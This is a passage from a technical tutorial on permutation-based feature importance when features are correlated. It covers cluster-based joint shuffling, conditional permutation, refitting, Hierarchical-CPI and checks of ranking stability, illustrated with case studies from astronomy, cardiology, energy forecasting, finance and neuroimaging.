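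The unchanged accuracy means that the kept features can replace the dropped ones without a visible loss. Pruning by single scores is dangerous, because an analyst who deleted every feature with a score near zero might have deleted all 30. *A New Perspective on Galactic Evolution* (2026), a study of the galaxy cluster Abell S1063, gives the same warning about its own data, where a galaxy's brightness in one infrared band is highly correlated with its brightness in two others.

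But the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence for this grouping. The creators of the tumour data searched all sets of one to four features and got an estimated accuracy of 97.5% from a linear rule with only three: worst area, worst smoothness and mean texture. If three well-chosen features are enough, many other groupings would probably pass the same test. The new ranking also can't be checked directly, since nobody knows the true importance of each cluster.

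### The choices in the example

An accuracy of 97% on 143 test cases means four or five errors. For four errors, the 95% interval runs from about 93% to 99%, so the smaller forest could be a percentage point or two less accurate than the first without the test results showing it. The two forests may also misclassify different tumours.

Accuracy is a blunt measure for the scores as well, because a shuffle can change many trees' votes on a tumour without changing the forest's answer. The scores in the first forest may therefore be tiny partly because of the metric, which clustering doesn't change. Recomputing them with the squared error of the predicted probabilities would separate the two causes. (Log loss is awkward here, because a forest can give the correct class a probability of exactly zero.)

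Keeping the first-listed feature of each cluster favours the means, because the table lists the ten means first, then the ten standard errors and then the ten worst values. A worst value is kept only if its cluster contains no means or standard errors. Worst area, one of the three features in the creators' rule, measures almost the same thing as mean radius, the first column. If the two share a cluster, this method keeps mean radius and drops worst area.

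For their DNA and RNA sequences, Saveliev and colleagues use a better rule, keeping the member of each cluster that their fitted models select most often. They also report every result for both the feature and its cluster, because near-duplicates split the selections and can each look unstable. For the tumour data, shuffling each cluster's features together in the first forest would avoid having to choose one.

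The cut at 1 was chosen by eye, and other analysts choose differently. *A New Perspective on Galactic Evolution* also uses Ward linkage but cuts at 0.5. With scikit-learn's distance, a cut at 0.5 joins two single features only if their correlation is at least 0.5 in absolute value. Choosing by eye does little harm if the analyst does it once and looks only at the tree. An analyst who tries several cuts and keeps the one with the highest test accuracy has used the test rows to select features, and the reported accuracy will tend to be too high.

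The correlations were computed on all 569 rows, a quarter of which are test rows, but this matters less because the clustering doesn't use the diagnoses. A later section covers how often retraining reverses the order of two features in these data.

### A sky survey with and without redshift

A group's score can change greatly when one feature outside the group is removed. In *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, Sadeghi and Karami (2026) sorted 3.65 million objects into galaxies, stars and quasars (the very bright centres of distant galaxies). The measurements come from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which observes visible light, and the infrared space telescope WISE.

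Sadeghi and Karami's random forest used 12 features. One was redshift, the stretching of an object's light towards longer wavelengths, which is larger for more distant galaxies and quasars and close to zero for stars. Eight were colours (differences in brightness between two wavelength bands) and surface brightness, and three described apparent size. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines the share of each class that the model identifies correctly with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, then averages the result over the three classes.

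They divided the features into five groups and shuffled each group jointly, first in the full model and then in a model trained without redshift. The table also gives sums of the single-feature scores from the full model.

| Group | Features | Sum of single scores | Joint score | Joint score without redshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift | 1 | 0.5307 | 0.5312 | – |
| Optical colours | 5 | 0.0473 | 0.0923 | 0.2927 |
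| Infrared colours | 2 | 0.0160 | 0.0190 | 0.2508 |
| Surface brightness | 1 | 0.0187 | 0.0182 | 0.1326 |
| Size | 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.1422 |

Joint shuffling in the full model doubled the score of the optical colours but hardly changed the ranking. The two infrared colours ranked fifth and sixth as single features, behind surface brightness in fourth. As a group they scored 0.0008 higher than surface brightness, but that difference is no more than the standard deviation of surface brightness's score, so the group and surface brightness are practically tied.

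The three size features are a radius, its logarithm and its reciprocal. They sort the objects in the same order or its reverse, so a tree can use any of them in place of the others. Their joint score is three times the sum of their single scores, as the formula for three exact copies with equal weights predicts. The match may be luck, because the formula assumes squared error and the single scores have only one significant digit. The order among such copies is also arbitrary. When Sadeghi and Karami resampled the data 30 times and ranked a larger set of 25 features by SHAP importance, redshift always came first, but the rank of the log radius averaged 12 with a standard deviation of almost 9.

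Even with joint scoring, size came last of the five groups. In the model without redshift, size scored 68 times as high and ranked third of four. Stars have redshifts within about 0.001 of zero, so a model with redshift can recognise them without using size. Without redshift, it has to use other differences, and one of the few left is that stars look like points while galaxies are extended.

Both scores are correct for their own models. Grouping recombined the importance that had been split among the three size features, but it couldn't measure how much size would matter without redshift. This matters because redshift normally comes from a spectrum, and future surveys will record spectra for only a small fraction of the objects they photograph. A published group score should therefore come with a list of the other features in the model.

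The infrared group shows a similar effect. Removing one of its two colours and retraining lowered macro-F1 by only 0.0002 in a model with 12 features, but by 0.0024 in a model with six. Sadeghi and Karami explain that the loss depends on whether the other infrared colour is available.

Shuffling redshift lowers macro-F1 by 0.5312, but training without it lowers macro-F1 only from 0.9830 to 0.9542, about an eighteenth as much. The retrained model can get much of the information from colours, four of which have Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 with redshift among galaxies. The same correlations are only about 0.15 among stars and range from −0.04 to −0.50 among quasars, so a correlation computed over all objects would mix three different relations. Shuffling also gives some galaxies the redshift of a star, and the model probably then classifies them as stars, whatever their colours.

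Sadeghi and Karami grouped features using physics rather than a dendrogram. A dendrogram would have produced the same size group, because the three size features are at distance zero from one another under Spearman correlation. For the optical colours, the physical grouping may be better, because one of the five is exactly the sum of the other four, and pairwise correlations can miss that relation.

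The physical groups aren't independent, though. Surface brightness is computed from the radius and the object's brightness, and it keeps its original values when size is shuffled. The model can still get some information about size from it, so 0.1422 may understate the importance of size.

These data have no ground truth for importance, but the known formulas relating the features provide a partial check, and they confirm that the size group contains only one piece of information. The retraining results are consistent with this. Adding the log radius, the reciprocal and surface brightness to ten raw measurements, which already included the radius, lowered macro-F1 slightly, from 0.9507 to 0.9492. The joint score of 0.1422 therefore supports measuring size, but not recording it in three forms.

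### Recognising people by their heartbeat

In other data, clustering confirms the top of the ranking and changes its interpretation. In *Interpretable machine learning for identifying individual-specific cardiogram signatures*, Tanasković, Lazarević and colleagues (2025) trained a forest to recognise 202 healthy young adults from 29 heartbeat features. The features came from the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, and the impedance cardiogram, which tracks its mechanical activity through the electrical resistance of the chest. The forest identified the right person in 99.17% of test cases.

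Tanasković and colleagues linked every pair of features with a Pearson correlation above 0.7 in absolute value and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gives the same clusters as single linkage with a cut at 0.3. They found seven clusters containing 25 of the 29 features, and shuffled the features in each cluster together. Accuracy fell most when they shuffled a cluster of five heights and slopes around the QRS complex, the sharp spike in an electrocardiogram. It fell least, by 0.17 percentage points, when they shuffled a cluster of three time intervals.

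Before clustering, eight features were in the top ten on all three measures used (impurity, permutation and SHAP importance). These eight included all five members of the cluster with the highest joint score, so the joint scores didn't overturn the ranking. But two more of the eight form a second cluster, and the last belongs to a third, so the eight features cover only three groups of related measurements.

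A forest trained on those eight features reached 96.92%. Another, trained on 12 features that two selection procedures agreed on, reached 98.17%. The 12 include all eight and two measures from the impedance cardiogram. Some of the improvement may come from having more features, but the gain fits the idea that a list full of near-duplicates leaves out useful information from elsewhere.

Tanasković and colleagues also tested directly whether correlated features replace each other, by shuffling one feature and recording how the impurity importance of the others changed. When they shuffled one of the QRS heights, the importance of the feature most closely correlated with it rose by 17%, compared with a median of 6% for features outside the cluster. Nearly all features correlated with the shuffled one gained importance, though the size of the gain didn't follow the strength of the correlation.

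The one exception was a time interval whose importance fell by 0.3%, although its Pearson correlation with the shuffled feature is 0.77. The Spearman correlation between the two is only 0.27, which suggests that a few extreme values produce most of the Pearson correlation. Trees use only the order of a feature's values, so the two features are poor substitutes in a forest and the exception is expected.

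The same problem affects one of the seven clusters, a pair with a Pearson correlation of 0.73 and a Spearman correlation of 0.39. Using Spearman's coefficient with the same limit would separate this pair and leave six clusters. Tanasković and colleagues describe the two correlation matrices as nearly identical and continue with Pearson's. The choice makes little difference for most pairs, but it determines whether these two features, both among the top eight, count as one group.

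This study also has no ground truth to check the ranking against. Tanasković and colleagues note that earlier research also found the QRS complex central to identification, which supports the top of the ranking. They are more surprised that the three intervals scored low, given their importance in physiology. But a measurement can matter for health and still differ little between healthy people. All three intervals also changed slightly when participants were angry, which makes them less suitable for identification.

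### Electricity demand

Rubattu and colleagues used joint shuffling earlier, in a study of electricity forecasts. They report a ranking of 36 clusters but not of the single temperature features, so the rankings before and after clustering can't be compared. The top cluster held temperatures from one and two hours earlier, followed by the clusters for 11 and 12 hours, three and four hours, and five and six hours earlier. The cluster of maximum temperatures from the same time on two successive days came fifth. The same five clusters ranked highest under all three metrics: the error of the hourly forecasts, the error in the size of the daily peak and the error in its timing.

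Rubattu and colleagues' tight cut at 0.1 puts the temperatures from two and three hours earlier in different clusters, so importance is still divided, now between clusters. Wider clusters might rank in a different order. The researchers note that the scores are more reliable when the clusters share less information.

They judged the results by forecasting error because they had no known ranking to compare against. Selecting clusters improved the hourly forecasts, as described earlier, but not the predicted time of the daily peak. The predicted time was off by an average of 0.91 hours without selection, 0.95 hours with a single selection after all features were added, and 0.91 hours with selection repeated after each batch.

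Rubattu and colleagues entered their forecasts in a competition with 78 teams, and the organisers scored them on a year of demand that the teams hadn't seen. In the qualifying round, their team came third for both the size and the timing of the peaks, and eighth for the hourly forecasts. These results test the forecasting system as a whole, so they can't show how much the clusters contributed compared with the model and the other features.

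### Insider trading

In *A Random Forest approach to detect and identify Unlawful Insider Trading*, Neupane and Griva (2024) used the same steps as the scikit-learn example, keeping one feature from each cluster. Their data were 3,984 share transactions by company insiders, half of them labelled unlawful. The 110 features described the insider's role, the company's finances and the market.

Before clustering thinned out the correlated features, shuffling a single feature lowered test accuracy by at most 0.10. Afterwards, the largest drop was 0.3. The top of the ranking changed much less than these drops did. Features recording the insider's role, such as whether the person was a company officer or owned more than 10% of the company, were prominent both before and after.

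Neupane and Griva take the drop of 0.10 as a sign that no feature looked important, contradicting the forest's accuracy of about 99%. But guessing would be right half the time on their balanced data, so permuting a single feature with a score of 0.10 removes a fifth of the forest's lead over guessing. The same conclusion is much more convincing in scikit-learn's case, where the drop is 0.012.

A forest with fewer substitutes for a feature relies more on that feature, so removing redundant features in almost any way would probably raise the highest score. The rise to 0.3 therefore isn't evidence that the second ranking is more accurate. The rankings also come from one example run out of 100, so they don't show how much the order varies between runs.

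Neupane and Griva labelled a transaction unlawful if the filer's name closely matched that of a defendant in a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The label therefore describes people more than individual trades, which could be one reason why features about the insider's role rank so high both before and after clustering. They drew the lawful half at random from millions of other transactions, some of which may have been unlawful but undetected.

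## Conditional importance and tests along the cluster tree

In the sky survey, retraining the forest without redshift harmed its predictions far less than shuffling redshift did. The smaller loss measures what redshift adds beyond the other features, which is what many users of importance scores want to know. The two main ways to measure this contribution are conditional permutation and retraining without the feature.

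### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

Conditional permutation needs a second model, which predicts the feature of interest from the other features. For a numerical feature, the procedure is:

1. Train the second model on the training rows.
2. Use it to predict the feature for every held-out row, and subtract the prediction from the actual value. The difference is the residual, the part of the feature that the others can't explain.
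3. Shuffle the residuals across rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row. The sum is the feature's new value there.
5. Run the original model on the changed rows and subtract the baseline loss from the new average loss.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 and average the results.

In the three-feature example, the best prediction of $X_1$ is $0.9X_2$, and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.44. A row with $X_2 = 2$ has a predicted $X_1$ of 1.8, and 95% of its new $X_1$ values lie between about 0.9 and 2.7. An ordinary shuffle would give this row a negative $X_1$ half the time.

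The result depends on the second model. If that model always predicts the feature's mean, the procedure is an ordinary shuffle. Even a good second model can produce unrealistic rows if the size of the residuals varies. The number of rooms varies more among large houses than among small ones, so a residual from a mansion can give a small flat an impossible number of rooms. Categorical features such as neighbourhood have no residuals, so the analyst can instead draw a new category from the probabilities that the second model predicts.

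### The original version for random forests

Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation for random forests in 2008. They note that an ordinary shuffle tests the hypothesis that a feature is independent of the target and all other features jointly. Analysts usually want to test only whether the feature is independent of the target among rows with the same values of the other features. For example, hospitals with more surgical complications have higher death rates, but this relation disappears among equally ill patients.

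Their method needs no second model because it uses the cutpoints already in each tree. For each tree, it takes all the cutpoints of the features correlated with the feature of interest and extends each one across the whole feature space, dividing the space into cells. It then shuffles the feature of interest among the out-of-bag rows within each cell, records the tree's loss of accuracy, and averages these losses over all the trees.

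In the twelve-feature simulation, this reduced the advantage of the correlated features. The two with coefficients of 5 scored about the same as the independent ones with coefficients of −5, which Strobl and colleagues count as a success. But the other correlated features explain 87% of each correlated feature's variance, so the exact conditional scores under squared error are 6.6 for a correlated feature with a coefficient of 5 and 50 for an independent one. The near-equal scores suggest that the cells were coarse and left much of the correlation in place. Nicodemus and colleagues repeated the test with larger trees, which have smaller cells. When the forests considered three or eight candidate features per split, the independent features scored higher than the correlated ones, although their scores varied widely.

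On real data, the method changed the ranking only moderately. Strobl and colleagues predicted whether 310 short protein fragments bind to a target molecule, using 104 chemical properties. Polarity at the third position rose from 11th to 7th place, overtaking two properties of the eighth position that were correlated with more influential features.

Users also have to choose which features to condition on. Strobl and colleagues used those whose correlation with the feature of interest was at least 0.2. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat this threshold as a setting that moves the score between the ordinary permutation score, which conditions on no other features, and a fully conditional score, which conditions on all of them. They prefer a score near the ordinary one for choosing a screening test that a clinic will use alone, and a score near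 the fully conditional one for choosing a test to add to an existing test.

Their software uses the p-value of a test for association to select the features to condition on. In large samples even a weak correlation passes such a test, so with a fixed threshold the score conditions on more features as the sample grows. Setting the threshold on the correlation itself avoids this.

### Refitting without the feature

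To compute refitting importance, the analyst trains one model on all features and another without the feature of interest, using the same algorithm, training rows and tuning procedure. The score is the second model's held-out loss minus the first's. Both models predict only on real rows, so extrapolation isn't a problem. But training has random elements, and the losses from two runs on identical data can differ by more than a small importance score. Averaging over several refits reduces this noise.

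A variant shuffles the feature in the training data, rather than deleting it, and then retrains the model. The feature then carries no information, but the number of columns stays the same, which makes the two models easier to compare. For instance, a random forest often uses the number of columns to set how many candidate features it considers at each split, so deleting a column can change that setting.

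Refitting and conditional permutation give the same ranking in a linear model fitted by least squares, if the features depend on one another linearly. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves this as Theorem 2. Each feature can be written as $X_j = \hat{X}_j + \delta_j$, where $\hat{X}_j$ is the best prediction of $X_j$ from the other features and $\delta_j$ is the residual. The coefficient of $X_j$ in the model is $\alpha_j$.

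If the analyst removes $X_j$ and refits, the other coefficients change to take over the part $\alpha_j\hat{X}_j$, since it depends only on the features that remain. The model loses only $\alpha_j\delta_j$, so under squared error the loss rises by

$$\mathrm{RI}_j = \alpha_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_j).$$

Conditional permutation replaces $\delta_j$ with an independent copy $\tilde{\delta}_j$. The prediction changes by $\alpha_j(\tilde{\delta}_j - \delta_j)$, and the loss rises by

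$$\mathrm{CPI}_j = 2\alpha_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_j).$$

The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in ordinary permutation. (The theorem as printed also puts the shuffle-and-retrain variant at twice the score for removal. Its proof, however, shows that the retrained model approaches the one without the feature, so the two scores should be equal.)

The table applies these formulas to the three-feature example, where $\mathrm{Var}(\delta_1) = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

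| Feature | Ordinary permutation | Conditional permutation | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.27 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| $X_2$ | 0.27 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| $X_3$ | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The refitting score of $X_1$ matches the loss in explained variance when $X_1$ is removed. The three features together explain 87.6% of the target's variance, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ alone explain 85%.

The evidence for nonlinear models comes from simulation. Hooker and Mentch computed conditional, refitting and shuffle-and-retrain scores for their ten-feature data, using forests, neural networks and linear models trained on 200 rows. Apart from random variation, all the methods ranked the features in the same order, and all moved the correlated pair down the ranking. An analyst can therefore usually choose between them based on how much computation they need and whether the goal is to describe one trained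 model or the learning algorithm.

### Bike rentals

Hooker and Mentch also compared two rankings on real data, using a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Most features ranked similarly under out-of-bag permutation and under shuffling and retraining. The main exception was temperature, which ranked high under permutation and low after retraining. Hooker and Mentch warn that an analyst who keeps only the top features by permutation might choose temperature over the year, even though the year added more.

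A retrained forest can probably use the dataset's feels-like temperature, month and season columns in place of temperature, so temperature's low rank doesn't mean that cyclists ignore the weather.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, later studied the same rentals with the "feels like" temperature as the only temperature feature. They trained a neural network on 17,333 hours and ten features. The "feels like" temperature ranked fourth by ordinary permutation, behind the hour, whether the day was a working day, and the quarter. Hooker and Mentch used a different model and set of features, so the two ranks aren't directly comparable.

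### Keeping new values within range

Shuffled residuals can push a feature outside its possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with two features that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. If a feature's predicted value is 0.98, adding a positive residual can easily produce a value above 1, where the model has no training data.

To fix this, they shuffle the residuals on a different scale. They replace each value with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96. On this scale, they predict the feature from the others, shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions. Then they convert each result to the value with that rank in the original data. New values can't leave the observed range, because even the most extreme result converts to the lowest or highest observed value. Borgonovo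 and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as real rows if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal on the normal scale.

A second version uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep the features' correlations but are generated without using the target. Borgonovo and colleagues generate the knockoffs on the normal scale and convert them back in the same way.

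They tested both versions on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature data. When the first two features have a correlation of 0.9, their exact conditional scores fall from 0.167 to 0.033. Both versions' estimates nearly matched the exact values for linear models and neural networks, but were more variable for forests.

The two versions disagreed on the Boston housing data. In the regression with product terms, the first version cut the score of the zoning feature ZN to 0.72, while with knockoffs it was still 54, which is implausibly high. Most values of ZN are zero, so no conversion can make it look normal, and the Gaussian copula describes it poorly. The crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65 under the first version. Access to motorways and the property tax rate then ranked highest, as they did in the neural network. The true ranking for these data is unknown, but agreement between models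 after the correction is some evidence that the correction works.

### Small steps instead of shuffles

Another way to avoid unrealistic rows is to change the feature only slightly. Accumulated local effects, a method for plotting how a model's predictions depend on a feature, divides the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of rows. For each row, it computes how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from the lower to the upper end of the row's interval and the other features stay fixed. It then averages these changes within each interval and plots the running total of the averages from left to right.

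Zhu and Apley use the variance of this curve as an importance score. Averaging can hide interactions, since a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others may have a flat average curve. To include interactions in the score, they skip the averaging and link individual changes from neighbouring intervals into many separate curves. The best version links changes from rows whose other features have similar values. Linking the changes by size exaggerates the scores for forests, whose predictions are jagged.

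For a linear model, the score is $\alpha_j^2\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$, half the ordinary permutation importance. In the three-feature example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would each score 0.14 and $X_3$ would score 0.36, so the method keeps the ordinary ranking while reducing the extrapolation. It doesn't measure what a feature adds beyond the others or combine the importance split between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Zhu and Apley tested the method on two features that were almost equal, using 100 samples of 200 rows. The target was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, so the features should have had similar scores. Across the retrained neural networks, ordinary permutation scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 for $x_1$ and 0.19 for $x_2$, compared with about 0.03 for both under the new method. The average scores were also higher under permutation, but only by two thirds, so the scores still varied much more relative to their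 average.

A second test used 10,000 rows and three models that all explained about 97% of the variance. By design, $x_2$ mattered more than $x_3$, and the two had a correlation of 0.9. Ordinary permutation ranked $x_3$ above $x_2$ in the forest, while the new method ranked them correctly in all three models. The new method makes two predictions per row for each feature. On a laptop, it took two or three seconds per feature, compared with ten seconds to a minute for 50 shuffles.

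Small steps help less when features are nearly identical. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact duplicates in the earlier model $c(X_1 - X_2)$, each small step in $X_1$ changes the prediction in proportion to $c$. The score is therefore $c^2$, which the data determine no better than they determine the permutation score.

Borgonovo and colleagues also built scores from these local changes, with less success. One averages the squared change over a single interval without adding up the changes, so doubling the number of intervals cuts the score of a linear feature to a quarter. On the ten-feature data, the score's values and ranking were both far from the truth.

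### Why conditional scores vanish

The main objection to conditional scores is that they fall towards zero as correlation rises. Paillard and colleagues point out that for two features with correlation $\rho$ and fixed coefficients, the scores are proportional to $1 - \rho^2$. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the score, 0.9 leaves 19%, and 0.99 leaves 2%.

The fall is steeper if the features' correlation with the target stays fixed, because the coefficients shrink too. The table shows the three-feature example at different correlations between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

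| Correlation | $X_1$, ordinary | $X_1$, conditional | Pair, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.052 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.98 |

Conditional scores are even smaller in larger groups. In the earlier group of ten features with mutual correlations of 0.9, each feature has a conditional score of 0.0013, about 1/800 of the group's score of 1.08.

Zhu and Apley consider this as serious a fault as extrapolation, and therefore reject conditional scores as measures of importance. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a coefficient of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, while an independent feature has a coefficient of 0.5. The conditional scores are 0.38 for each of the correlated features and 0.50 for the independent one, so the independent feature ranks first even though its coefficient is half as large.

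That goes too far, because a low score correctly shows that the analyst can drop one feature. As with the two copied groups earlier, the mistake is to conclude from two low scores that the analyst can drop both.

Hooker and Mentch mention a correction that divides the score by the share of the feature's variance that the other features can't explain. For $X_1$, dividing 0.052 by 0.19 restores the ordinary score of 0.27. But the formula is exact only for linear models, and for near-duplicates it divides one tiny, noisy number by another. Hooker and Mentch consider it more reliable to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain, because the joint score can't be calculated from the scores of single features.

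### Conditional scores for groups

If the analyst replaces a whole cluster with values that fit the features outside it, correlation within the cluster no longer lowers the score. For a group $G$ whose effect $f_G$ adds to that of the other features, and a model that has learned the relation exactly, the score under squared error is

$$\mathrm{CPI}_G = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(f_G(X_G) \mid X_{-G}\big)\big].$$

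A group's conditional importance reflects only the variation in the group that features outside it can't predict. Since $X_3$ is independent of the pair, the pair's conditional score is 1.03, the same as its joint permutation importance. Two clusters that duplicate each other would both score zero, so the clusters have to be reasonably distinct.

Chamma and colleagues developed this into a test called block-based conditional permutation importance. A random forest predicts all the features in a group from the features outside it. In one version, the analyst shuffles the residuals and adds them back to the predictions. In the other, the analyst draws new values for each row from training rows that fall in the same leaves.

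The test divides the average rise in loss by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. If the samples are large and the model is close enough to the best possible predictor, an irrelevant group has a 5% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. This rate applies to each group separately, with no correction for the number of tests.

Chamma and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 rows with 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and one feature in each of five groups affected the target. They varied the correlation between groups from 0 to 0.8 and ran each setting 100 times. With a neural network, conditional permutation kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, while ordinary joint shuffling produced too many false positives when the groups were strongly correlated.

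Conditional permutation of a random forest did better than ordinary shuffling but still exceeded 5% when the correlations were strong. The forests explained about 80% of the variance and the networks about 95%, so the forests probably didn't meet the requirement of a near-optimal model. Ordinary joint shuffling ranked the groups about as well as the conditional version, so an analyst who only needs a ranking can often use the simpler method. Reporting which groups are significant requires the conditional version and an accurate model.

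They also predicted the ages of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, from groups of brain measurements and social characteristics. All but one of the brain groups were significant at the 0.001 level. Lifestyle and education were among the strongest groups even after conditioning on the brain measurements. When the network used only the significant groups, its predictions were off by 2.9 years on average, which was not visibly worse than with all groups.

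### Testing every node of the tree

Chamma and colleagues took their groups as given. With groups from clustering, the result depends on the cut, and a cut that is too high hides which features matter, while one that is too low makes the scores vanish. Hierarchical-CPI, the method that Paillard and colleagues proposed in 2025, scores every cluster in the tree instead:

1. Build a tree of the $p$ features with Ward linkage. It has $p$ single features and $p - 1$ merges, so $2p - 1$ nodes in total.
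2. Divide the rows into folds and train the model on all but one of them.
3. For each node, predict its features from all features outside it, draw new values for them, and compute the rise in loss on the remaining fold.
4. Repeat this for every fold, and test whether each node's average score is above zero with a t-test over the folds.
5. Raise each node's p-value to the largest p-value among the clusters that contain it, if that is higher than its own.

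In the last step, if a cluster has a p-value of 0.03 and one of its features has 0.01, the feature's p-value becomes 0.03. A feature can be significant only if every cluster above it in the tree is significant. The method doesn't cut the tree, so it avoids the usual problems with Ward heights, but Ward linkage still determines which groups it can find.

The cluster tree in the three-feature example has five nodes. All three features together score 1.75, the pair of $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores 1.03, $X_3$ scores 0.72, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ score 0.052 each on their own. In a small sample, the pair would probably be significant, but neither of its members would be. The analyst could then report that the pair matters and that the data can't show which member is responsible.

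Paillard and colleagues prove that if the analyst multiplies every adjusted p-value by $p$, the chance of any false finding among non-overlapping nodes is at most the chosen level. This holds even if the analyst picks the nodes after seeing the results. Whenever a cluster of irrelevant features is found significant, so is the largest irrelevant cluster that contains it. These largest clusters never overlap, so there are at most $p$ of them, and multiplying by $p$ is enough.

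The proof assumes that each node's p-value is valid, which again requires a near-optimal model. The t-test is also a weak point because it ignores the overlap between the folds' training sets. This overlap made uncorrected intervals too narrow for repeated refits.

A simulation supports the guarantee despite these concerns. Paillard and colleagues generated 400 rows with 124 features in five blocks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Within a block, neighbouring features were strongly correlated and distant ones less so. The target depended on only 5 or 10 features when the relation was linear, and on 5 when it was curved. They used ridge regression for the linear relation and a neural network for the curved one, and repeated each setting 100 times.

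Hierarchical-CPI controlled the proportion of runs with any false finding, even when correlations were very high or the noise was strong. It distinguished relevant from irrelevant features at least as well as conditional permutation of single features. SAGE, a Shapley-based measure that divides the model's accuracy among the features, took far longer to compute and can't distinguish a useful feature from one that is merely correlated with it.

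### Brain regions and dementia

The dementia study used brain scans of 1,616 people: 760 healthy, 529 with mild cognitive impairment and 327 with Alzheimer's disease. The features were the average density of grey matter in 116 regions, and the model was a linear support vector machine. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, 0.78 for Alzheimer's patients from people with mild impairment, and 0.74 for people with mild impairment from healthy people.

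In the comparison between Alzheimer's disease and mild impairment, Hierarchical-CPI selected the hippocampi, part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen and the thalamus. SAGE selected all of these regions and several others. Earlier studies link Hierarchical-CPI's selections to Alzheimer's disease, which makes the result plausible but can't show whether the regions that only SAGE selected are false positives.

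In tests along the tree, neither the left nor the right caudate was significant alone, but the cluster of both was. Their correlation is 0.84, so in a linear model each keeps at most 29% of its ordinary score after conditioning on the other. A ranking of single regions would have missed the caudate, and a fixed cut of the tree would have found it only if it grouped the two together without unrelated regions.

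### Passing importance down

Sometimes a significant cluster is too large to be useful. Paillard and colleagues analysed the brain waves of 1,234 healthy people to predict whether their eyes were open or closed. The 442 features were the signal strengths at 26 electrodes in 17 frequency bands, and every pair had a correlation above 0.9. Hierarchical-CPI found no significant features at the 5% level.

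They therefore added a rule that passes a cluster's importance down to its two parts, from the top of the tree to the single features. The parts' conditional scores often add up to much less than the whole cluster's score, and the rule divides the missing amount between the parts so that the sums agree. In the three-feature example, the pair scores 1.03, but its members' scores add up to only 0.10. By symmetry, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each get 0.52, half of the pair's importance. $X_3$ keeps its 0.72, so it still ranks first among single features, although the pair ranks above it.

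When the two parts differ, the published formula doesn't match its explanation. If both parts have scores clearly above zero, the formula splits the missing amount equally, but the explanation splits it in proportion to their scores. If neither score is clearly above zero, the formula splits it in proportion and the explanation splits it equally. The mismatch matters most when only one part is clearly important. The explanation leaves the weak part's score unchanged to avoid false findings, whereas the formula adds the entire missing amount to it. An analyst should check which version the software uses before interpreting the results.

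With this rule, 55 of the 442 features became significant, and a model using only those achieved 96% of the full model's performance. Most of the importance was at the back of the head around 10 Hz, where earlier research found that the signal gets stronger when people close their eyes. SAGE spread the importance over many more frequencies and electrodes.

Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof the error guarantee still holds under the rule. A useless copy of a useful feature can receive half of their shared importance and become significant. The passed-down scores are suitable for locating a signal within a region, such as part of the scalp, but they are weak evidence that a particular electrode adds something the others don't.

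### Cost and what the tests cover

The table gives the number of models for 100 features and ten-fold cross-validation, assuming 20 clusters for the block-based method. The main model predicts the target, and the helper models predict features from other features.

| Method | Main models | Helper models | Error guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting without each feature | 1,010 | 0 | Each feature separately |
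| Conditional permutation of each feature | 10 | 1,000 | Each feature separately |
| Block-based conditional permutation | 10 | 200 | Each group separately |
| Hierarchical-CPI | 10 | 1,980 | All findings in the tree together |
| Hierarchical-CPI with importance passed down | 10 | 1,980 | None proved |
| Accumulated local effects | 10 | 0 | None |

Helper models can be much simpler than the main model, so conditional permutation usually takes less computation than refitting if the main model is a large neural network. If the main model is a linear regression, refitting is faster and needs no assumptions about how the features depend on one another. Large clusters increase the computation for each helper model because it has to predict many features at once. Chamma and colleagues added a layer to the neural network that compresses each group into a few numbers, which roughly halved the computing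 time for ten groups of 100 features.

The guarantees for refitting and conditional permutation have the same form, and both depend on a model close to the best possible predictor. With a few dozen features and clusters that have clear names, the block-based test, corrected for the number of groups, is usually enough. The full tree is worth the extra computing time when no single cut of the tree is convincing, as with the brain regions, and when a reader needs to know how far the data can narrow down a finding.

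## Checking whether the ranking is stable

A significance test shows whether a cluster matters, but a ranking depends on the differences between clusters, and those can change when the analyst retrains the model. To find out how much the order depends on chance, the analyst repeats the whole analysis and compares the results:

1. Draw a random 80% of the rows for training and hold out the rest.
2. Build the cluster tree from the training rows and cut it by the same rule as in the main analysis.
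3. Train the model with a new random seed, repeating any tuning.
4. On the held-out rows, compute the permutation importance of every feature and the joint permutation importance of every cluster.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 at least 20 times.
6. Compare the rankings from every pair of runs, first for features and then for clusters.

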